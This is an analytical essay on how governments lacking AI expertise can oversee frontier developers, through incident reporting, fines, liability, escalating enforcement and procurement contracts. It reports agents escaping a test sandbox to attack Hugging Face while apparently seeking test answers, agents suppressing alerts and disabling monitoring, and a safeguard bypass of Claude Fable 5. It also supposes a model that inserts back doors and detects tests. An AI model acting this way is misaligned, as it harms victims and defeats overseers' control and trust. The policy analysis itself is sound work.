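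Neither comparison required a better risk model than the banks' own. An AI overseer could copy the second comparison by asking several developers to assess the same model under their own frameworks. If one developer consistently found less risk than the others, the overseer would know to send its few experts there. The method fails if all the developers underestimate the risk to the same degree.

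The interest rates suggest that a company's commercial decisions can reveal what it believes, so an overseer could also compare the risk assessment a developer sends to officials with what it tells its insurer or its own security staff. A developer that rates a model as low risk but won't let its own employees use it without supervision should have to explain the discrepancy.

Bank regulators eventually limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own risk models. Under a reform agreed in 2017, those models can't reduce the bank's total risk-weighted assets, on which the requirement depends, below 72.5 per cent of what the standard rules would give. The equivalent for AI would be a set of minimum safeguards that every frontier developer must have, however safe it judges its model to be. Choosing the safeguards would take expertise, but officials wouldn't have to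 settle every dispute over a developer's risk estimate.

### Incidents as evidence

An overseer can often interpret an incident more easily than a safety case. If an AI agent breaks into a company, that company can usually say what happened to its computers. The incident also tests the developer's claims, because a developer that said it monitored its agents closely has to explain why it didn't stop this one.

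In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said they had apparently been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

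The order of events matters for anyone designing a reporting law:

- **11–13 July:** the attack takes place.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses it.
- **20 July:** OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announces the incident publicly.
- **26 August:** OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports.
- **30 September:** California's attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena.
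- **16 November:** the attorney general sues.

The victim disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew it was involved. OpenAI then took a day to make its role public, ten days after the attack began. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery (Mayer Brown, 2025), so it would have expired on 4 August. New York's 72-hour limit would have expired on 23 July, and the EU code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July. A developer with poor monitoring discovers incidents later, so its reporting deadlines are later too.

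It isn't clear that American state law would have required a report. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the kinds of critical safety incident in New York's law, which follows California's closely. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the attack on Hugging Face caused neither. A model's deception of its developer can also count, but only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether agents that broke out of a cyber test met that description. An overseer without experts needs a plainer trigger, such as any unauthorised action by a model on a computer outside the developer's control.

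The attorney general's complaint shows how much depends on the definition. It alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A non-expert can see that gap, but whether it shows concealment depends on how serious the undisclosed incidents were and whether OpenAI had a duty to publish them. No court has yet ruled. The lawsuit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law. OpenAI's spokesperson told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem, and that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major laboratory had identified.

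Other outsiders can also press for answers. After the attack, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. Both state laws also let members of the public report critical safety incidents. An official report can be short. IRMI's account of New York's reporting rules lists the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. An official would need to ask for more to learn whether the company had missed earlier warnings.

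### Comparing reports from different sources

A safer developer can report more incidents than a more dangerous one if it notices a larger share of them. Suppose Company A has 100 incidents in a year and notices 80, while Company B has 300 and notices 30. If both honestly report what they notice, A looks much worse than B.

An overseer can correct for this with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose customers, victims and security researchers independently discover 20 incidents at each company. A had already reported 16 of its 20, which suggests that it notices about 80 per cent of its incidents and has had about 100 in all (80 ÷ 0.8). B had reported only two of its 20, which suggests that it notices 10 per cent and has had about 300 (30 ÷ 0.1).

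The calculation requires no knowledge of AI, though somebody has to match the two sets of reports. It assumes that outsiders and the company notice incidents independently. If both tend to find the conspicuous incidents and miss the subtle ones, the estimate will be too low. An estimate based on only two matches is also very uncertain, so B's figure is better treated as a reason to investigate than as a fact in an enforcement order.

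Reporting rules also create a conflict between learning about incidents and punishing them. Aviation authorities grant some immunity to people who report mistakes, because fewer mistakes would be reported otherwise. An AI overseer could be lenient when a developer promptly reports an incident, and much stricter when the overseer learns of one from a victim. Developers would then have a reason to report incidents they could have hidden.

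On 18 November 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would widen incident reporting and have the state itself set baseline safety standards, with independent testing throughout training and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The recommendations are not law, but the legislature returns on 7 December and the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would also require incident reports, but Tam notes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none has passed.

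### Legal protection for insiders

Employees can alert an overseer before an incident and explain what the evidence means. They have a good record of detecting corporate fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the federal securities regulator.

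In 82 per cent of the fraud cases with a named employee, that person reported being dismissed, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities. Money made a difference to whether employees came forward. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered, employees brought 41 per cent of the cases to light, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. But fraud usually breaks a clear rule, whereas an AI researcher may be worried about a risk that colleagues honestly judge to be small.

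In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees asked for more protection for workers at AI companies in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California State Assembly analysis quotes the letter as saying that the companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". SB 53 later prohibited retaliation against some employees who report catastrophic risks and required large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

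Late amendments reduced the number of people the whistleblower protection covers (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). It now applies to employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds a falsified test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The law also limits protection to reports made to certain recipients. These include the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not outside evaluators such as METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. If that was the reason, this part of SB 53 might not have helped him. California could extend the list to any auditor or evaluator to whom the developer has given access.

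An overseer can use a whistleblower's report without first knowing whether it is right. It takes an expert to assess a claim like "The company's monitoring is inadequate", but an ordinary investigator can follow up on "The company turned off monitoring for the night of 3 March, and the log is in this folder". Officials can ask insiders for specific claims like this and pass technical disagreements to a testing institute. They also need to protect the source, which is difficult when only a few people had access to the evidence.

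### Failures that nobody reports

Incident reports and outside complaints usually arrive after something has gone wrong. That is tolerable when the first failure is small enough to learn from, as it was for Hugging Face's customers. But the Lion Air crash killed the people on board, and the FAA still did not ground the aircraft in time to prevent the second crash.

Some failures also produce no reports. A criminal who gets useful help from a model has no reason to complain about it, and the victim may never learn that AI was involved. Employees can only disclose what they have seen, and models can interfere with what they see. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the attorney general's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress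 alerts and disable monitoring. If agents do this undetected, the developer can honestly report no incidents, and its staff will have no reason to doubt the report.

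## Penalties, liability and withdrawal orders under uncertainty

A developer that expects nobody to notice a failure will discount whatever penalty the law threatens. The economist Gary Becker set out the arithmetic in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let *G* be what a company gains from a violation, *p* the chance that the authorities detect and punish it, and *F* the penalty. The penalty deters the violation when

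*pF* ≥ *G*.

Suppose a developer would gain $500 million by launching a model before finishing the safety tests it promised, and expects a 10 per cent chance of getting caught. The penalty must then be at least $5 billion to deter the early launch. The EU can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of its turnover, which is $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. That fine would deter the launch only if the chance of getting caught were at least 83 per cent.

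### Maximum fines

Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three American states set far lower maximums. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

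| Law | In force | Maximum for a developer with a $20 billion turnover | Largest gain this deters if the chance of detection is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 | $600 million | $60 million |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $100,000, then $300,000 |
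| Illinois SB 315 | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million | $100,000, then $300,000 |

Nobody can have paid a fine under the New York or Illinois laws yet, and no fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models appears to have become public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face relies on older laws.

California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. New York's cut theirs from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, AI Law Wiki reports. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. An earlier Californian bill would have capped penalties at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones (Future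 of Privacy Forum). For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, those caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

Small fines can still enforce duties when it is obvious that a company has neglected them. If a developer publishes no safety framework, the chance of detection is close to 100 per cent, and $1 million probably exceeds what it saved by not writing one. The state laws mostly punish failures of this kind. California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement, failing to report an incident or violating its own framework. Illinois can also fine a developer for failing to obtain the yearly audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Neither state lists releasing a dangerous model as grounds for a fine in itself, so officials can impose a fine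 without deciding whether a model is dangerous.

The fines do much less to deter a developer from hiding a bad test result. Hiding it may gain the developer hundreds of millions of dollars, the chance of detection is low, and the laws exempt false statements made in good faith. To punish such a developer, the state has to show what the developer's staff knew as well as what the model could do.

Total penalties will depend largely on how courts count violations. If each of 50 unreported incidents counted separately, the maximum would be $50 million in California and $148 million in New York or Illinois. The EU's larger fine also covers refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. An official can recognise a refusal without technical training, so the fine is probably most useful against refusals when an overseer lacks experts.

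### Why larger fines don't make up for weak detection

A government with few experts cannot rely on Becker's formula as a low-cost way to deter violations. Under the formula, a government that catches only one violation in a hundred would set the fine at a hundred times the gain. This fails for three reasons.

A company can't pay more than it has, so at a 10 per cent chance of detection, no fine can deter a developer with $1 billion in assets from a violation worth more than $100 million. A government may also hesitate to bankrupt a company whose models its own agencies and hospitals use, and a developer that expects this hesitation will be deterred even less.

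Larger fines also make concealment more profitable. Suppose a developer could halve its chance of being caught, from 10 to 5 per cent, by keeping fewer records and limiting what its staff write down. With a $600 million fine, concealment saves the developer $30 million on average. With a $5 billion fine it saves $250 million, so the developer can afford to spend much more on it. If the concealment works, the fine needed to deter the violation doubles to $10 billion.

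The third difficulty is that tests are sometimes wrong, and a larger fine makes each mistake more costly. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a test catches 80 per cent of the unsafe models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It flags 80 unsafe models and 90 safe ones, so 53 per cent of the flagged models are safe. False alarms outnumber correct warnings because there are nine times as many safe models as unsafe ones.

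These mistakes also weaken deterrence, because a developer that makes its model safe still has a 10 per cent chance of being fined, only 70 percentage points lower than if the model were unsafe. To outweigh a gain of $500 million, the fine must be about $714 million, and developers of safe models will pay $71 million each on average. If the overseer can test only one model in ten, the fine must be $7.1 billion, and nine of the 900 developers with safe models would each have to pay it.

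Repeating the test helps more than raising the fine. If the overseer tests the 170 flagged models again and the second test errs independently of the first, it flags 64 unsafe models and nine safe ones. Only 12 per cent of the models flagged twice are safe, but 36 unsafe models escape punishment instead of 20. An overseer could respond to a first flag with a mild, reversible measure, such as a short delay, and reserve fines for models that fail twice. Repeating the test adds little, however, if both tests share a flaw.

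### More inspections or better-chosen ones

If large fines can't replace detection, an overseer might inspect more often. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a second trial in Gujarat that tested this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, who had run the experiment on pollution auditors, worked with the same regulator to double the rate of its own inspections at one group of plants. They assigned the extra inspections at random so that officials could not choose where to go.

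The plants with extra inspections complied only slightly more than the others. Duflo and colleagues attribute this largely to poor targeting, since the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they inspected half of all plants less than once a year, but might make ten visits to a plant they expected to be among the dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues used the trial to model how the regulator chose its targets, and in their simulations, inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment measured the weak effect of the extra inspections directly, but the threefold difference depends on the model being right.

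Gujarat's officials had useful hunches because they knew the local plants. An AI overseer that can't interpret a developer's test results has less to guide it, but it can still look at complaints, incident reports and contradictions between a developer's statements. It should probably base most inspections on these signs and assign the rest at random, so that no developer can rule out an inspection. If officials can choose freely among only five or ten developers, they could also use inspections to harass a company the government dislikes, a risk that matters less among hundreds of factories.

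### How a weak rule can lower safety

Penalties also have to fall on the right company. Often a developer builds a general-purpose model and a second company, a specialist, adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a rule aimed only at the specialist can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version of their model, the developer brings the product to some level of safety and the specialist then raises it further. A safer product earns more revenue. If the two companies split the revenue equally and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds, the outcomes are as follows:

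| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Safety of the final product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The final product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| The developer must reach 0.5 and the final product 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.4 lowers the product's safety from 0.5 to 0.4, because the developer knows that the specialist must make up any shortfall or leave the market. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist still earns a small profit by raising safety to 0.4 alone. The developer loses some revenue but saves its entire safety cost, so its profit rises slightly. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and a minimum of 0.6 raises safety to 0.6.

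Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies share the revenue in a game of this form, some weak rule backfires. The rule backfires because it binds the specialist but not the developer. When a rule binds both, each can rely on the other's effort, and both can earn more than they would without a rule. This may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

The model also depends on the regulator being able to measure safety and strictly enforce the minimum, which a regulator without expertise can't do. Its warning applies most directly to laws that regulate hospitals, banks and other users of AI but leave developers alone. The laws in California, New York and Illinois instead put duties on developers.

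Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, also argue for aiming frontier rules at large developers, for more practical reasons. Many proposals cover any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Officials would then have to decide whether to count failed training runs or computing used to produce training data. Smaller models can also outperform larger ones that cross the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest covering companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing, and an ordinary accountant could check most of that spending.

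### Leaving the question to a court

Liability lets a government avoid deciding in advance whether a model is safe. The developer releases it, and if someone suffers harm, a court decides whether the developer must pay. By then there is an actual injury to investigate, the court can order the developer to hand over documents, and each side has a reason to find experts who will challenge the other's.

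SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million (Ball and Ramakrishnan). The attorney general could have sought damages from a developer whose failure to take that care caused such harm.

A duty of reasonable care only postpones the technical question, because a judge or jury must eventually decide which precautions were reasonable. Strict liability makes a developer pay for harm it causes however careful it was, so the court does not have to judge its precautions. The court must still decide whether the model caused the harm, which is hard if a criminal used the model along with other tools.

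In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell identified four conditions that determine whether liability or regulation works better. Catastrophic harm from AI meets some of these conditions more fully than others.

Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator. Frontier developers usually do. But a developer's precautions depend on its own estimate of the risk, so liability won't lead it to spend money preventing a catastrophe it wrongly thinks is impossible.

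The strongest reason not to rely on liability to prevent catastrophes is that a developer can lose no more than its assets. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion and cuts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one percentage point. It reduces society's expected losses by $10 billion. For a developer with $50 billion in assets, it reduces expected losses by only $500 million, so the developer won't pay for it.

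Victims may not be able to sue successfully, because harm may take years to appear or they may never learn that a model played a part in it. If courts would hold the developer responsible for only one in four such harms, it would pay a quarter of the damage on average. A very large disaster would attract investigators, but the developer may not survive long enough to pay.

Courts cost less than regulators when harm is rare, because a lawsuit costs nothing until there is something to sue over, while a regulator has to pay its staff every year. For frontier AI this saving is small. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten companies at the American frontier, so even an expensive regulator would cost little compared with the damage it might prevent.

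Liability is therefore a poor main defence against catastrophes, but it can work well for harms a developer can afford, such as $20 million of repairs after an AI agent breaks into a company's systems. The Illinois fines don't directly help the company in that case, because only the attorney general can enforce the law.

### Raising the pressure in steps

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that a regulator begin with persuasion and escalate only if a company doesn't cooperate. The steps run from advice through warning letters, civil penalties and criminal penalties to suspending and finally revoking a licence. Most companies never go beyond the lower steps, partly because they know the regulator can use the higher ones.

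This suits an overseer that often makes mistakes. Asking for an explanation costs the developer of a safe model very little, so it doesn't matter much if half of such requests turn out to be unnecessary. The overseer can also decide when to increase the pressure by looking at the developer's conduct instead of judging the model. For a reported weakness in a safeguard, it might proceed as follows:

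1. Ask the developer for a written explanation within two days.
2. Have an outside tester repeat the disputed result on this model and on a weaker one already on sale.
3. Require the developer to block the disputed behaviour while the tests continue.
4. Fine a developer that misses a deadline, refuses access or gives an answer that its own records contradict.
5. Suspend the model.

A developer could use the lower steps to delay a suspension. If each of the first four took six weeks, the suspension would come after 24 weeks, when a model sold for only six months would be nearly obsolete. The deadlines for each step therefore have to be short, and the overseer must be allowed to skip steps when the possible harm is severe and irreversible.

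Each step in escalating penalties must also be a credible threat. American law has few steps between the mildest penalties and the most severe. The states can impose modest fines, while in June 2026 the federal government could conduct voluntary reviews or use its export powers to take a model off the market worldwide. In the case of Fable 5, the federal government went from a request to an order under its export powers in about a day.

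### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Someone close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

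Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found that wording requests in a certain way led Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon notified Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the finding on 11 June, during a call arranged to discuss something else. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Politico's source instead said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios found that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

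The two sides describe what happened next differently. David Sacks, the White House adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Amodei argued during the calls that the bypass was narrow. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

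The letter relied on export controls, which governments normally use to keep goods such as advanced chips from other countries. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the letter the first known use of these powers to restrict a particular frontier model. If the danger was that criminals could misuse Fable 5, export controls were a poor fit, because an order aimed at foreigners would have let American criminals keep using the model while excluding Anthropic's own foreign engineers. The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time and switched the models off for everyone.

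Anthropic objected that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It did not think this justified withdrawing a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and thought that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

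Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was out of proportion. She told Axios that the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

Anthropic later tested other models and reported that three less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. If Anthropic's results are right, the bypass was real but gave attackers no ability they couldn't already get from other models.

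Anthropic also trained a new filter to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said the filter stopped the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and that in the rest the model might give only information too vague to help an attacker. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The filter also blocks more harmless requests from programmers, so the settlement inconvenienced ordinary users too.

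On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that accurately describes CAISI's view, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards in place when the government ordered the suspension.

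Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, assign staff to work alongside government testers, and provide computing power for the testers' research. It also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate the severity of bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A non-expert could follow a comparison with weaker models, but would need help to judge the effort involved in an attack.

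### The case for acting before proof

The government had reasons not to wait for these tests. Anthropic had described models of this class as too dangerous for unrestricted release. A large technology company that had invested in Anthropic had reported that it could get past the safeguards, and a senior official said the National Security Agency had verified the findings, according to We Got This Covered. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites Politico's report that officials believed they had "proof" and regarded export controls as a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

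Officials may also have suspected that someone was already using the bypass. A source cited in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. It is unclear how the White House learned of this, and Anthropic said officials never raised it in their conversations about the bypass.

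The best argument for acting early is that the government can reverse a suspension but not a successful attack. Suppose a suspension costs Anthropic and its customers $50 million a day, and a serious bypass could cause $20 billion in damage. A three-day suspension costs $150 million, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.75 per cent chance of preventing such an attack. On the evening of 12 June, an official without specialist knowledge could reasonably have thought the chance was that high. Waiting for proof would have let the developer, which wanted to keep selling the model, control how long the public remained exposed.

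Officials who couldn't judge the bypass themselves also treated Anthropic's reaction as evidence. Someone familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". Judging a company by its conduct is sensible when officials can't judge its product, but Anthropic's conduct was ambiguous. A developer would have resisted a shutdown whether it knew the bypass was harmless or was overconfident.

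One weakness in the government's case is that a narrow bypass is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry has narrow bypasses. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model's safeguards are seriously inadequate. If testers find a narrow bypass in all inadequate safeguards and in 95 per cent of good ones, finding one should raise that estimate only to 10.5 per cent. The NSA may have confirmed that Amazon's technique worked, but that wouldn't show that the technique gave attackers anything they couldn't get elsewhere. Trying the same requests on a weaker model would have been much more informative, and testers could probably have done it within a day or two.

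The argument therefore justifies a suspension of a few days much better than one of nearly three weeks. At $50 million a day, keeping the controls in place until 30 June cost about $900 million, which would be justified only if they had at least a 4.5 per cent chance of preventing the $20 billion attack. By then, officials had also had time to make the comparison. They could still have acted at once under an order that lapsed after 72 hours unless government testers confirmed in writing that the bypass added to what attackers could already do.

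### Requirements that nobody has stated

The order affected other developers too. An administration official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the government before release. Another person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his team had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*. The review process the president had created earlier that month was officially voluntary.

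Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made the argument in detail in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written while the controls were still in force. He thought companies needed permission to release a frontier model, but nobody could tell them how to get it because the administration itself didn't know what would satisfy it. Without a standard, even a safe developer can't show that it complies, and Ball reasoned that officials will refuse every request.

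Ball accepted that the risks were serious and that the government was right to want to address them, but he objected to the effects of doing it this way. Developers recover much of what they spend on training a model in the few months before rivals catch up. The public went without Fable 5 for 19 days, which is about a tenth of a six-month sales life. He also argued that developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use a model, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to release it. In the essay, Ball says he is not speaking for OpenAI, which was facing limits on GPT-5.6 at the time.

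Part of this prediction proved wrong, since officials can evidently approve a model without a published rule. The government restored Fable 5 without a public standard, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September after submitting it for review. But Ball's narrower complaint still holds, because the framework the White House finalised in August remained secret. A developer preparing a release could not look up how severe a bypass must be to justify a suspension, or what evidence would lift it.

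Keeping the standard secret has some advantages for the government. A developer that knew the exact threshold might aim just below it, and officials who learn something new can respond without rewriting a rule. But an unstated standard makes it hard to tell whether officials apply the same test to everyone. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, and Sacks denied that the dispute influenced the order. Outsiders can't confirm or refute that denial without knowing how the government would have treated a company on better terms with the White House.

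Unclear standards can also discourage developers from sharing information. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned after the order that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. The danger is greatest for minor weaknesses, which developers find often and could easily keep to themselves. A developer that believes reporting one might cost it three weeks of sales has a reason to fix it quietly, and the government loses information that could have helped it recognise a serious bypass later.

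## Contracts, grants and staged payments

A government buying a model can reject it because the vendor's answers were unconvincing, without proving a violation. It can also insist on terms that no law requires, and pay only for results it can see. But money influences only companies that want it, and paying for results works only if the government can tell whether it got them.

### Four things to pay for

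| The government pays for | What it must be able to verify | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Effort, such as researchers' hours | Timesheets and receipts | A careless search costs as much as a careful one |
| A milestone, such as a finished prototype | That the thing exists and fits the description in the contract | The company reaches the easy milestones and never the hard one |
| Performance in use | The result in real conditions, and how much of it the vendor caused | Luck or the customer's own staff may explain the result |
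| A prize for reaching a published goal | That an entry reached the goal | Companies that can't fund the work themselves stay out |

Payments for effort suit research whose outcome nobody can predict, because an accountant can check them. The payer of a prize has almost nothing to do until the end, when it needs a decisive test. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had such a test for its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used programs, so they could judge the entries without understanding how any of them worked. The finalists' systems found 86 per cent of the planted flaws and repaired 68 per cent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million.

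Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when someone has several tasks and the payer can measure only some of them, strongly rewarding those tasks draws effort away from the rest. For example, a vendor that earns a bonus for each software flaw it reports may report hundreds of trivial ones. If a buyer cares mostly about something it can't measure, a flat fee may work better than a bonus.

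### A contract for finding software flaws

Suppose an agency will pay $10 million for an AI system that finds flaws in the agency's software. A good system finds 80 per cent of them and a poor one finds 60 per cent. The agency has nobody who can inspect the model, but it can write a contract that favours the good system.

The contract starts with an acceptance test. The agency hires specialists to prepare 100 programs with one planted flaw each and 100 they believe are clean, and keeps all of them secret. The vendor passes if its system finds at least 70 of the flaws. A good system passes more than 99 per cent of the time and a poor one about 2.5 per cent. The contract also has to limit false alarms on the clean programs, because otherwise a system that flagged everything would pass. Preparing the programs takes expertise, but a clerk with the answer sheet can do most of the scoring.

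The vendor might neglect the system once it has passed the test. Suppose keeping it up to date costs $2 million a year, and a neglected system finds only 60 per cent of flaws. The agency pays $7 million on acceptance and withholds $3 million for a year, during which it pays independent researchers to look for flaws in the same software. They find 40, and the vendor gets the $3 million if its system had already reported at least 28 of them. A well-maintained system reaches that figure 96 per cent of the time and a neglected one 13 per cent, so maintenance raises the vendor's chance of payment by 83 percentage points. Maintenance is therefore worth its $2 million cost to the vendor if the agency withholds more than about $2.4 million.

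The third term is a warranty. For two more years, the vendor pays $100,000 whenever an outsider finds a serious flaw in code that the system had passed as clean. If 40 serious flaws exist and outsiders find them all in that time, a good system will have missed about eight and a poor one about 16. The warranty would cost the good system's vendor about $800,000 and the poor system's vendor about $1.6 million. A vendor that knows its system is poor has to charge more or accept a smaller profit.

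All three terms work because flaws are common and outsiders can find them. The agency gets about 40 pieces of evidence in a year without relying on the vendor's word.

### Why the same contract can't prevent rare harm

Suppose the agency also lets the system repair the code. The vendor promises that the system will never insert a back door, a hidden way for an attacker to get in, but it does so once in every 100,000 jobs.

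The 200 programs in the acceptance test have a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing this. If the agency gives the system 20,000 jobs in the first year, the system has an 18 per cent chance of inserting at least one back door. Back doors are hard to spot, so suppose people notice only one in ten within the year. The vendor then has a 98 per cent chance of collecting its $3 million, and its expected loss is about $60,000.

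If fixing the problem would cost the vendor $5 million, the agency would have to withhold about $250 million, 25 times the price of the system, to make the repair worthwhile for the vendor. A warranty doesn't solve the problem either, because an attacker might not use the back door until the warranty has expired, and the damage could exceed the vendor's assets. Even a much larger acceptance test may find nothing if the model recognises the test programs as a test.

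The agency can still change the job it gives the system. A system that can only read code and write reports can't insert a back door, though it could leave a flaw unreported. A network engineer who knows nothing about AI can check that the system has no permission to change files. The agency gives up automatic repairs but no longer has to rely on a promise it couldn't check.

### A bomb detector that detected nothing

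A buyer can use a product every day without learning whether it works. James McCormick, a British businessman, sold thousands of ADE 651s, handheld devices with a swivelling aerial that supposedly pointed towards explosives. Many went to Iraq, where guards used them at checkpoints. The devices had no working parts. McCormick had based the design on a novelty golf ball finder that cost about $20, and prosecutors estimated that he made £50 million.

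The detector was a credence good for the guards, the people who relied on it most, because they had little chance of discovering through use that it did not work. If one car in 10,000 carries a bomb and a guard checks 200 cars a day, the guard meets a bomb about once in 50 days. A device that never moves is right about the other 9,999 cars. Guards could blame perfume when the detector pointed at a harmless car, and a bomb it missed might explode across the city, with nothing to connect the explosion to the checkpoint.

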